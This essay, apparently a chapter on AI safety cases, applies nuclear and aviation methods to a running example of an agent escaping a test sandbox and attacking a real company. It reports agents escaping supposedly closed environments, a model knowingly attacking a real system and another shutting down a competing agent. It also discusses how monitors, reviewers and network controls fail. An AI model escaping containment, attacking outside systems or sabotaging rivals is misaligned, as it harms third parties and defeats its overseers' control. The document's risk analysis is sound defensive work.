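Presley and colleagues object that floors can give the same probability to an accident with two or three chances for operators to recover as to one with four or five. The ranking then no longer shows where training would help most. In an EPRI example, operators have tens of hours to start cooling a pool of water, a simple task that they practise often. A typical calculated error probability of 1 in 100,000 can still make failure at this task look like an important cause of core damage. EPRI also reports that the NRC's floor pushed some inspection findings out of the category for very low risk.

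These critics work for the nuclear industry or its consultants, and floors make plants look less safe. But they accept the reasons for having floors, including that the quality of dependence analysis varies and that a very low figure can lead the regulator to overlook an important accident. They propose leaving the floor out of the main calculation, then repeating it with a floor of 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million. If the result stays within the acceptable limit, the analyst records this and stops. Otherwise, the analyst examines the accidents responsible and describes in detail how the crew would recover from them.

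In the running example, the author can likewise report the estimate, label the figures that lack evidence, and set those figures to 1 one at a time. Setting E to 1 raises the result by a factor of 1.8, while setting C to 1 raises it by a factor of 20, so the doubt about C matters much more. Since the developer cannot measure C, it would do better to make sure that a misled agent has nothing real to attack.

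## Excluding a path from the analysis

Running the test on a machine with no connection to the outside world is the surest way to leave a misled agent nothing real to attack. The author might then want to exclude the path in the running example. An excluded path adds nothing to the calculated total risk, and reviewers have little reason to look at it again, so a wrong exclusion can go unnoticed for longer than a wrong estimate.

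### Which reasons can justify an exclusion

An author can leave a path out of the analysis if evidence supports the claim that it cannot happen or is too rare to matter. For example, an inspection might show that the test machine has no network hardware, or an upper bound on the path's probability might lie far below the risk that the safety case tolerates. Being unable to estimate the probability does not justify leaving the path out, because the path may still be common. At the start of 2026, nobody could have said how often an agent would mistake a real company for part of a test, and within months it had happened several times.

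There is a reasonable case for leaving such paths out of a calculation, since one invented figure can make the result unreliable even if the other figures come from data. But an author can still address the path without giving it a probability. The FAA does this for some failures in an airliner's brakes, much as it does for evacuation equipment. Another rule limits the effect of a brake failure by requiring that a single failure at most double the distance the aircraft needs to stop.

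An AI developer who cannot estimate step C can limit the damage in a similar way, for example by giving the agent only passwords that don't work outside the test. The path then stays in the safety case with a bound or a qualitative argument.

### The FAA's "not foreseeable" rule

The FAA normally requires manufacturers to assume that any single part can fail and to ensure that no single failure leads to a catastrophe. Paragraph 7.3.2 of its guidance allows one exception. A manufacturer may treat a failure as "not foreseeable" if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur, except together with an unrelated failure that would itself be catastrophic. The manufacturer may not use probabilistic methods to reach this conclusion.

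The paragraph gives no reason for the ban, but the FAA notes elsewhere that data on component failures are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates. A manufacturer allowed to justify an exclusion by calculation might rely on those data. The ban also makes an exclusion easy for a reviewer to challenge without a rival calculation, because one informed person's serious doubt is enough to show that the conclusion is not unequivocal.

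Two other parts of the guidance make it harder to justify excluding a path. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. All five steps of the running example would therefore count as one failure if a wrong test description caused them. The FAA also warns that most structural parts of an aircraft's systems can fail for reasons other than fatigue and existing damage, so a manufacturer can't assume that a part will never fail just because it meets the requirements on those two. Similarly, a test showing that the firewall works doesn't rule out an escape through a faulty DNS server.

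### Practical elimination and incredibility of failure

Nuclear regulators use the term "practical elimination" for ruling out accidents that could release a large amount of radioactive material, such as a core melt in which the material bypasses the containment building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) allows the designer to show either that the accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, that it is extremely unlikely. For instance, a reactor whose chain reaction weakens as it heats up has a physical limit on some kinds of power surge.

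Designers may use probabilities in the argument, but they have to allow for gaps in knowledge of severe accidents. WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, adds that a designer cannot claim practical elimination merely because a calculated probability falls below a general cut-off. If a reasonable design change would reduce the risk further, the designer should still make it.

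British engineers developed "incredibility of failure" arguments for parts such as reactor pressure vessels, where a burst could overwhelm every safeguard. Operating experience alone cannot support such a claim. By the rule of three, even 20,000 reactor-years without a burst would support only an upper limit of about 1.5 in 10,000 per year. The arguments therefore combine evidence from careful design and manufacture, pressure tests, calculations of the largest crack the vessel could tolerate, and inspections that would give warning before it failed.

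Such an argument is weaker if its kinds of evidence could all be wrong for the same reason. If the steelmaker's records are false, the design and the crack calculations may both be wrong, and only the tests and inspections still support the argument.

### Screening by a cut-off

Analysts who face thousands of paths often drop those with a calculated probability below a cut-off. This saves effort, but the result depends heavily on how they calculated the probabilities and divided up the paths.

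Suppose the cut-off is 1 in a million per run. If the steps are independent, the running example has a probability of 5 in 10 million, so the analyst drops it. If the steps are dependent, the probability is 3.5 in 100,000, which is 35 times the cut-off. But an analyst could split this path into 100 versions, one for each company the agent might attack. If all were equally likely, each would have a probability of 3.5 in 10 million, and the analyst would drop all of them, although the total risk would be unchanged.

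Small paths can also add up. If an analyst drops 500 paths that each have a probability just below 1 in a million, their combined probability could be almost 5 in 10,000, or almost five times the limit in a safety case that tolerates one harmful run in 10,000.

An author can avoid these problems by combining similar paths before screening them, comparing their upper bounds with the cut-off, and limiting the total risk from dropped paths. If that limit is 1 in a million (1% of the tolerated risk), 500 dropped paths can average at most 2 in a billion each.

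| Approach | What the author has to show | Role of a calculated probability |
|---|---|---|
| FAA, "not foreseeable" | Any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that the failure would not occur | Not allowed |
| Incredibility of failure | Several kinds of evidence agree that the part will not fail | Cannot carry the claim alone |
| Practical elimination | The accident is physically impossible, or extremely unlikely with high confidence | Allowed, but meeting a cut-off is not enough |
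| Screening | The path falls below a cut-off | Decides the matter |

The FAA's rule is the strictest of these. An AI developer could almost never meet it with an argument about how a model behaves, but would have a better chance with an argument about a physical fact, such as whether a cable exists.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show how an assumption can remove a path from the analysis without anyone recording the exclusion. The account below follows *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, in which the US National Transportation Safety Board examined how Boeing had assessed the system involved. The board published it in September 2019, while both accident investigations were still going on.

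The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push the nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS, which brought the nose down by adjusting the stabiliser, a surface on the tail. A high reading from either of two sensors that measured the wing's angle to the airflow could activate MCAS. Pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS would act again five seconds later if the reading was still high.

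Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It classed this as a "major" hazard, two levels below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would respond in time. It expected them to recognise the problem readily, be able to counter it with normal control movements, act immediately to relieve the force on the control column, and follow memorised procedures. These assumptions were consistent with FAA requirements and guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft models.

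Boeing had pilots test the hazard in a simulator that moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the force on the column and noticed the nose drop. Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that could cause this movement, so the tests left out the sensor's other effects, including warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall.

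On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The stick shaker activated during take-off, and the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. After the crew retracted the flaps, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each movement but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

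A different crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down movements, the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moved the stabiliser. He reconnected it, saw the problem return, and disconnected it again. The crew completed the flight by adjusting the stabiliser by hand.

Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual, telling pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used them on 10 March 2019, after two automatic nose-down movements. By then the aircraft was so far out of balance that they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before impact. The crew made two brief corrections, and five seconds later the software pushed the nose down again.

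All three crews responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts could affect pilots. One faulty sensor had both activated MCAS and set off the alerts that made the problem harder to diagnose. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt told reporters that there was a gap between the assumptions and what these crews experienced.

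Boeing had in effect excluded the branch of the event tree in which pilots respond late or turn to a different procedure. Nobody had shown that this branch was impossible or extremely rare. A joint study by the FAA and industry had reported in 2002 that no methods existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. So nobody could estimate the probability of a late response, and the safety assessment continued as if pilots would never respond late. Because the hazard class determined how strict the design requirements were, this assumption also weakened the requirements that might have protected the aircraft when the assumption proved wrong.

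The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- require Boeing to reconsider its 737 MAX assessments in light of every alert that pilots might face, and to change the design, procedures or training where necessary;
- require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified transport aircraft;
- tell regulators abroad about the problem;
- develop methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures;
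- write those methods into its regulations and guidance;
- develop design standards for systems that show pilots which failure matters most;
- require such systems on transport aircraft.

An AI developer could repeat Boeing's mistake with the reviewer in step E. A drill that plants one alert in a quiet queue tests how the reviewer responds to that alert alone. A real escape might also cause failed logins, broken test scripts and dozens of other warnings, so the drill should reproduce the cause and all its effects.

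### What "no route exists" has to mean

Without a network route, step A cannot occur, so the path cannot begin. The developer no longer needs figures for C, D and E on this path, including the two that lack evidence. But the safety case now depends on the claim that no route exists, and the July and September incidents each began in an environment that the developer had believed was closed.

The evidence for excluding a path has to be strong if the developer will stop checking for it as a result. In the version of the running example with dependence, the chance that a run starts with an open route that the check has missed is 0.01 × 0.55, or 0.55%. Suppose the author is 99% sure that no route exists, so the developer stops the pre-run checks. Each run then has a 1% chance of being exposed, almost twice as high as before. The later steps are the same in both cases, so the probability of the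 path almost doubles too. To make the path ten times less likely than the original estimate, the author would need to be about 99.95% sure. If the author is wrong, every run in the environment would be exposed, rather than one in 180.

How much evidence the author needs, and whether the path can be dropped, depends on which claim the safety case makes:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Can the author drop the path? |
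|---|---|---|
| The prompt states that there is no internet access | None of any use, since the statement does not close a route | No |
| Staff have blocked outside connections | A connection test from each machine | No, but the figure for A may fall |
| Only a few necessary services can reach outside | Attempts to break out through each service | No, unless every service withstands them and reviewers agree that no way out remains |
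| The machine has no wired or wireless link to any connected system | Physical inspection, and control over who can attach equipment or carry data in and out | Yes, for escapes over a network |

### OpenAI's position on live internet access

OpenAI's experience since July suggests that few training environments could support the claim in the last row. After the Hugging Face incident, the company reduced the connections its models might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication services. It then had AI agents search for weaknesses, and they found vulnerabilities in almost every one of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI says it has since patched the software and tightened the network restrictions.

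In October 2026 OpenAI announced that, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, "the responsible approach is to conduct frontier model training with no internet access". OpenAI will keep this policy until its safeguards improve. *Rogue AI threat*, from the news agency IANS, reports that OpenAI also requires the limits on an agent's access to hold against sustained and sophisticated attempts by the agent to get past them, which is a more demanding standard than protection against careless staff. A capable agent might search for weak points in the network, so a long record without escapes is weaker evidence of safety than a long record without ruptures would be for a pressure vessel.

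OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers the period from training to public release. According to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that developers cannot rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. A sandbox is an isolated environment where software can run without affecting other systems. OpenAI now combines sandboxes with virtual machines and barriers at the edges of its network and cloud systems.

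This position is sensible, but it does not exclude the path. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* reports that complete isolation is not yet feasible because some monitoring and testing still needs outside connections. Citing the policy as proof that no route exists would therefore claim more than OpenAI does. The policy supports a lower figure for A, or an upper bound on it, and the rest of the path stays in the analysis.

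Cutting off the internet does make escapes easier to detect. When an agent has legitimate internet access, the monitor and the reviewer have to judge whether each connection is permitted, and in steps D and E both judge wrongly. If no outside connection is permitted, any connection is a violation. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* that OpenAI's system automatically stops the work when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. An automatic stop could avoid the errors in D and E, provided that the monitoring detects the connection and the stop comes before any harm.

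IT之家 also describes a control that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This control would not help in step E, where the reviewer dismisses the alert and never gives the instruction.

The restriction also covers only part of a model's lifecycle. Once OpenAI's staff start using a model internally, they may give it access to the wider internet and the company's chat system and code. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment, system safeguards and live monitoring. An exclusion that was sound for training would no longer apply.

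OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It acknowledged that this documentation would be hard to make as rigorous as that used in aviation or nuclear power. A list of excluded paths, with the evidence for excluding each, would be a useful part of it.

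### When an exclusion is sound and when to reopen it

An author who wants to exclude a path should be able to meet these conditions:

- The safety case names the path, states whether it is impossible or too rare to matter, and gives the systems and period to which this applies.
- A claim of impossibility does not depend on a person or a model behaving correctly, and no informed reviewer has a serious doubt about it.
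- A claim of rarity uses an upper bound that allows for dependence, and all the dropped paths together stay within a stated limit.
- People who did not build the environment have tried to prove the claim wrong, with help from agents at least as capable as the one under test.
- The path stays on a list of exclusions, together with the events that would reopen it.

The developer should reopen the exclusion if any of the following happens:

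- monitoring records an outside connection, even a harmless one;
- staff add a service, change a supplier or update software at the boundary;
- a more capable model enters the environment;
- another developer reports an escape by a route that could also exist here;
- someone finds a fault in a test that supported the exclusion;
- the model moves to a use that the exclusion did not cover.

Until the developer has investigated, the author should put the path back in the analysis and set A and B to 1. If a route did exist, the developer also has to find out when it opened and search the records of every run since then.

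## Arguing for safety without a number

A safety case author can neither estimate the probability of some paths nor exclude them. In step C of the running example, the agent mistakes a real system for part of the test and acts on it. This step has no credible probability, and cutting the outside connection can't always exclude it, because some tests need one. The author can still keep the path in the safety case and argue for safety from design, process and evidence. Feakins and colleagues note that safety engineers and AI researchers both accept such qualitative arguments, and that most analysis in AI safety cases so far is qualitative.

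### What separates an argument from reassurance

A safety argument needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and evidence that would have looked different if it were. "We tested the agent extensively and take safety seriously" is too weak a claim, because it could be true of an agent that attacks the first real company it meets. A trial in which the agent meets a convincing imitation of a real company provides useful evidence, because a careless agent would probably attack the imitation. Thousands of runs in which the agent never encountered an outside system would look the same whether or not it would have attacked one, so they don't meet the standard.

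The author should also list the defeaters, which are doubts that would break the argument if true. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute distinguish doubts about the claim, the evidence, and the inference from evidence to claim. "The agent attacked a real company last month" contradicts the claim. "The network log misses some connections" weakens the evidence. "The agent recognised the imitation and behaved better than usual" breaks the inference even if the log is accurate. Doubts like this are easy to overlook because nothing in the data looks wrong.

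An answer to a defeater has to cite something the author did or found. Writing "We consider this unlikely" only repeats the claim. If the author has no answer, the safety case should list the defeater as open.

### A written argument for step C

Suppose a cybersecurity test needs a live connection to a software registry, so the developer cannot cut the machine off. An argument for step C, with invented evidence, might read:

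- Claim: in this test, this version of the agent will not break into or change an outside system because it has mistaken the system for a target.
- Argument: the agent does not have to guess what is real. The prompt lists the address of every target and says that everything else is real. Each target also carries a digital signature, which the agent's tools check before they attack. A shared company name or a surprising date should therefore not mislead the agent.
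- Evidence: staff built an isolated copy of the network and added decoys that looked like real companies but had no signature. The agent came across a decoy in 60 runs and attacked none of them.

| Defeater | Answer | Status |
|---|---|---|
| The agent recognised the decoys as a trial and behaved better than usual | Staff searched its written reasoning and found no such remarks | Open, since an agent may recognise a trial without writing it down |
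| The agent writes its own tool, which does not check signatures | In half of the runs, staff disabled the supplied tools | Answered for these tasks |
| The agent looks elsewhere because it cannot reach its target | In 20 of the runs, the target was unreachable | Answered for these tasks |
| Staff put a real company's address on the target list | Someone outside the team looked up the owner of every address | Answered until the list changes |
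| A new version of the agent behaves differently | Staff repeat the trial before using a new version | Answered for one version |

By the rule of three, 60 runs without an attack support an upper limit of about 5%, but only for encounters that resemble the decoys. Nobody knows how closely real encounters would resemble them, so the author uses the trial to test the claim rather than to measure C. A single attack on a decoy would have refuted the claim.

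The claim deliberately excludes the case where an agent knows a system is real and attacks it anyway, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, so that case needs a separate argument. The open defeater also limits what the argument can support. A reviewer might accept the argument for an agent with few means of doing damage but reject it for one with powerful attack tools and hours to use them.

### Levels of rigour for aircraft software

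Aircraft manufacturers have long had to argue that software is safe when they cannot measure its failure rate. Butler and Finelli showed that testing would take far too long to confirm the very low failure rates required of the most critical flight software. DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, therefore requires more rigorous development for software whose failure would be more serious.

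| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives to meet |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

The objectives include tracing each requirement to the code that implements it and reviewing the tests. At Level C, the tests must run every statement in the program. At Level A, they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. The higher levels require more checks by someone other than the developer. A manufacturer cannot convert a level into a failure rate, so meeting all 71 objectives does not justify using "1 in a billion" in a calculation.

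The approach depends on choosing the right severity, which Boeing did not do for MCAS. It also assumes that engineers can say what each part of the code is for. Nobody can do this for the billions of numbers inside a language model. But the signature check, the network controls and the alert queue in the running example are ordinary software, and a developer could build each to a level that matches the harm its failure would cause.

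Feakins and colleagues see a possible parallel in the safety levels that AI companies set for their models. These levels currently rest on voluntary commitments. Feakins and colleagues would like industry standards to back them, as in car making, though they acknowledge that engineers have long had reservations about such levels.

### Designing for errors that people will make

In response to reports on the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA) developed a method for flight decks that examines what happens after a crew error instead of how often the error occurs. GAMA's *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (2024) tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict the probability of crew error.

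A team of human factors specialists, pilots, system designers and safety engineers breaks the crew's work into tasks. It then goes through a list of ways each task could go wrong, such as acting too late, turning a knob the wrong way or misreading a display. For each error, the team describes the consequences and rates their severity, first without the design's safeguards and then with them. An error whose rating drops from "catastrophic" to "major" deserves close attention because the lower rating depends on the safeguard.

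The next table adds possible equivalents for step E, in which the reviewer dismisses a real alert.

| What the safeguard does | On the flight deck | For the reviewer | Lowers the severity rating? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the error from having an effect | Logic that blocks reverse thrust in the air | The run stays paused until a second person agrees to continue | Yes |
| Helps the person notice and correct the error | An alert and an undo function | A new alert when the agent starts to copy data, with a button that stops the run | Yes |
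| Helps the person manage effects that cannot be undone | Controls that let the crew fly on safely | A way to cancel stolen passwords and warn the system's owner | Yes |
| Makes the error less likely | A guard over a switch | A clearer label on the alert | No |

In normal flight, an error is acceptable if its worst remaining effect is "major" or less. Otherwise the manufacturer must improve the design. It may consider likelihood only after it has considered every practicable safeguard, and then only to judge whether the error is "reasonably expected in service". The manufacturer must justify this yes-or-no judgement.

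The team can therefore find weaknesses before anyone has error data. GAMA points out that a simulator test may miss an error because it is rare, and that asking pilots to watch for it may change how they behave. An AI developer could still ask whether a dismissed alert can be reopened in time, even though the drills for step E are missing.

However, GAMA recommends assessing one error at a time, and assumes that nobody made a mistake before the crew boarded. An AI developer who copied this would miss a wrong test description that misleads both the monitor and the reviewer. There is also no fixed severity limit for errors that pilots make while responding to a failure, as the 737 MAX crews had to, because the failure already has its own severity. Instead, the manufacturer has to show that the aircraft gives the crew timely information and that its design minimises further mistakes.

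### Anthropic's first report on misalignment

AI developers have begun to publish long qualitative arguments about misalignment, the risk that a model acts against what people intend. In October 2025 Anthropic released one about Claude Opus 4, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report describes itself as practice for possible later obligations under the company's safety policy. It concludes that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of the model acting on its own in ways that substantially contribute to a later catastrophe.

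Bowman (2025), the lead author, says in the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team chose the name "risk report" because "safety case" suggests rigorous methods backed by decades of statistics, which AI safety does not have.

The team had planned three largely independent arguments: that the model was not capable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of committing it, and that staff would notice and stop an attempt. Bowman says none of them quite worked:

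- Without monitoring, current models are capable enough to do considerable harm.
- He is fairly convinced that the models have no hidden malign intentions, but cannot rule out that something in a particular situation throws a model off its normal behaviour.
- No leading developer has all the infrastructure needed to show convincingly that it would catch an attempt.

They instead listed nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model tampering with safety research or stealing its own weights (the numbers that make up the model). They defended a few dozen small claims, then spent a couple of pages on each pathway explaining how the evidence fitted together. By February 2026 Anthropic was using a list of eight pathways.

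Most of the last few months of work went into asking hundreds of people who would notice if the model did something strange, whom they would tell, and how fast anyone would respond. This revealed a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking and that mattered to two or three pathways. Someone writing only to reassure readers would probably not have found it.

This kind of evidence would give Step C limited support. Anthropic (2025) argues that its evidence is strongly reassuring about harms that require a model to work reliably for a long time while avoiding detection, but less reassuring about other harms. An agent that mistakes a real company for part of a test may cause harm with a single wrong action, and it has no reason to hide that action.

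### What "very low" and "low" mean

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that the pilot report used "very low but not negligible" to mean that the models posed no "significant risk" of autonomous actions that "contribute significantly" to a later catastrophe. To judge how low the risk is, readers must still decide what counts as significant.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The Japanese trade press article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (ITmedia) links the change to behaviour in tests, including an experiment in which Mythos 5 shut down a competing agent. Anthropic accepted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low", so choosing between the two ratings takes some judgement.

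*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an outside walk-through posted on LessWrong, explains the argument. To assess the risk of harm through the eight pathways, Anthropic separates three types of misalignment and breaks the risk from each into factors. It then rates most of the factors in words and argues for those ratings.

| Type of misalignment | Does it exist? | Would it cause catastrophic harm? | Would the harm get past the safeguards? |
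|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High: staff have seen examples | Low | Low |
| Unknown, affecting behaviour in general | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, appearing only in some situations | Low, combined with the next column | Low, combined with the previous column | Low |

The breakdown shows critics which factor to challenge, but verbal ratings cannot be multiplied to give an overall probability. Suppose one reader takes "low" to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 10%. For known misalignment, if "high" means close to certain, the first reader gets 1 in 10,000 and the second gets 1 in 100. They could agree with every rating and still disagree about whether to release the model.

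Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a similar difficulty in how its claims combine. The claim that unknown, severe and general misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four arguments, two of which support only "unlikely" and two "somewhat unlikely". Several modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they would fail for different reasons. But according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, many of the claims assume that models are unlikely to be able to misbehave without leaving evidence. If that is wrong, several arguments could fail together. Anthropic lists this possibility first among its limitations, which identifies an important defeater but does not rebut it.

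Outside reviewers have challenged ratings of this kind without offering figures of their own. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it found several supporting claims weak, and said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. How much that record supports the rating depends on how reliably such incidents would be detected. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic had not adequately supported a "very low" rating for a different risk.

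A review's value depends on what the reviewers could see. For the pilot report, METR could request information from many parts of the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they call relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

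### How differently people read the same word

People can agree on a verbal estimate while disagreeing about the risk it describes. The intelligence analyst Sherman Kent gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 he and his colleagues agreed to call a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When he later asked them what odds they had had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

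Experiments have since found similar differences among readers. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, tested how people understood sentences from the UN climate panel, which defines "very unlikely" as a probability below 10%. Readers tended to place the panel's terms closer to 50% than it intended, and they differed widely from one another. Putting the numerical range beside the term brought their readings closer to the intended meaning. Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study covering 24 countries.

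These were mostly members of the public reading about the climate, and a safety board may do better. But experts read such phrases by the conventions of their own fields. A climate scientist may take "very unlikely" to allow anything up to 10%, while for an aviation engineer "extremely improbable" means about 1 in a billion per flight hour.

An author who uses a word such as "low" should therefore state its range wherever it appears. If "low" is defined as below 1%, the reviewer knows what the evidence has to support, even though the definition is not an estimate. If the author cannot defend any range, it is more honest to make a narrower claim without a rating, such as the one about decoys.

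### OpenAI's proposal for training

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It says the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard to match because each new level of capability brings complex behaviour that nobody designed.

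The Indian Express describes the main measures. Developers should:

- avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks;
- track how often models recognise that they are in a test, and set thresholds that block further progress;
- keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach it to hide its intentions;
- have versions of the model in training attack the test environment to find gaps;
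- store records of what agents do in a form that nobody can alter;
- pause a run automatically when live monitoring detects serious misbehaviour.

Several of these would address steps in the running example. An automatic pause would reduce the harm from a dismissed alert, and unalterable records would help investigators establish whether step C had occurred. To turn such a list of practices into a safety argument, OpenAI would still have to say what each measure is meant to prevent, what evidence would show that it had failed, and why the measures together are enough.

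In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator thezvi doubts that the proposal would be sufficient but thinks fully implementing it would be far ahead of current practice. The guidelines do not cover the use of models after training. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and again before public release.

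### Criticisms from safety engineering and from MIRI

Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as aviation, but leave out much of what those industries do. If none of the methods carry over, that history is no reason to trust an AI safety case. One published example cites evidence for its claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but gives no argument connecting the evidence to the claim.

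Feakins and colleagues' larger objection is to relying on tests at release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development. The group wants AI developers to record hazards from the start, show how each decision in training reduced them, and name someone who accepts the remaining risk.

OpenAI's guidelines partly address this because they apply during training. Anthropic's August report also argues from how the company trained its models, but that argument supports only a rating of "somewhat unlikely", one of the two weakest among the four. Engineers can explain why a thicker turbine blade is less likely to break, but AI developers often cannot explain in the same way why a change in training made a model safer. A full record of development would therefore help, but it would provide less assurance than it does for an engine.

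Feakins and colleagues report a different worry from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of gathering evidence throughout development. Bowman's file permissions are a small example in their favour, although an open-ended search for problems might have found them too.

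In their essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Collman and colleagues object that developers identify individual risks instead of estimating the total. Their example is Anthropic's 2025 policy, which left highly persuasive models out of its commitments because the company did not yet understand the risk well enough. They would accept a well-supported upper bound on the risk as a reason to leave it out, but not a lack of understanding.

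They are right about the omission, but their remedy, a numerical total that includes unknown risks, is harder to defend when the largest term would be a guess. Anthropic has since added a separate claim that its eight pathways are sufficient. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* finds the argument for this claim unsatisfying because it amounts to saying that the company tried hard to think of other pathways. The experiments with shortened fault trees suggest that such an effort should provide little reassurance.

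Collman and colleagues also suggest a way to read such documents that needs no numbers. They insert the words that the companies left out of their frameworks, so "the risks posed" by a model becomes "the risks we assess to be posed". An author can revise the argument for step C in the same way, changing "the agent does not attack real companies" to "the agent did not attack any of the decoys in 60 runs". A reviewer can then ask whether the decoys were realistic.

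## Adding up the paths and judging the whole case

A safety board has to approve or refuse the tests as a whole, even if the author has treated each path differently. The harm in the fault tree is an attack on an outside system during a test, and the next table lists four paths to it. The developer plans 10,000 test runs and tolerates at most one harmful run in 10,000. The tests need a live connection to a software registry on the list of approved addresses. The new figures are also invented.

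| Path and treatment | Figure per run | Basis | Main doubt | What would change the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Estimated:** staff put a real company's address on the target list, and the agent attacks it | 3 in 100,000 (interval 1.5 to 6) | 30 wrong addresses in 10,000 past lists; the ownership check missed 10 of 1,000 planted ones | Real mistakes may be harder to spot than planted ones | A new way of preparing lists, until the developer has measured it |
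| **Bounded:** the running example, with C and E set to 1 | At most 1.3 in 1,000 | Figures for A, B and D | How strongly B and D depend on earlier errors | Evidence that would support a figure for C |
| **Excluded:** the agent reaches a nearby device by wireless | None | An inspection found no wireless hardware | Someone may attach an adapter | Any new equipment, or a recorded wireless signal |
| **Qualitative:** the agent mistakes a system it can reach through the registry for a target | None | No attacks on decoys in 60 runs | The agent may have recognised the decoys | An attack on a decoy |

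### Keeping unquantified paths in view

Along a path, the author multiplies probabilities, but to combine paths the author adds them:

P(harm by any quantified path) ≤ P(first path) + P(second path) + …

This holds however the paths depend on each other. If two paths occur in the same run, the sum counts that run twice, so it can be too high but not too low. With the upper end of the interval for the first path, the total is at most about 1.3 in 1,000, or 13 times the limit.

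Adding up only the estimates would treat the other three paths as impossible, and only the wireless path has evidence for that. The resulting total, 3 in 100,000, would make the system look safer than the evidence supports. Wherever the safety case gives a total, it should also state what the total leaves out, for example: "At most 1.3 in 1,000 per run, not counting harm through the registry connection or from causes we have not listed."

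The bound on the running example is the main obstacle, so the developer might add a control that stops a run automatically when the agent contacts an unapproved address. If the control stops all of 1,000 trial connections before any data moves, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3% on its failure rate. That limit replaces the figures for D and E, so the bound falls to 0.01 × 0.55 × 1 × 0.003, or about 1.7 in 100,000. The control doesn't help with the first path, because a wrong address on the target list counts as approved.

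The total is now at most about 8 in 100,000, which leaves about 2 in 100,000 for the registry path and everything unlisted. The decoy trial supports an upper limit no lower than 5% per encounter with a real system. If the agent has such an encounter in more than one run in 2,500, the trial cannot show that the path fits within the remaining margin. The board then has to decide whether the qualitative argument is convincing, or ask for a design change. For example, the developer could replace the live registry with a local copy, so that the agent can download packages but has no outside system to attack.

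### Passing confidence up the argument

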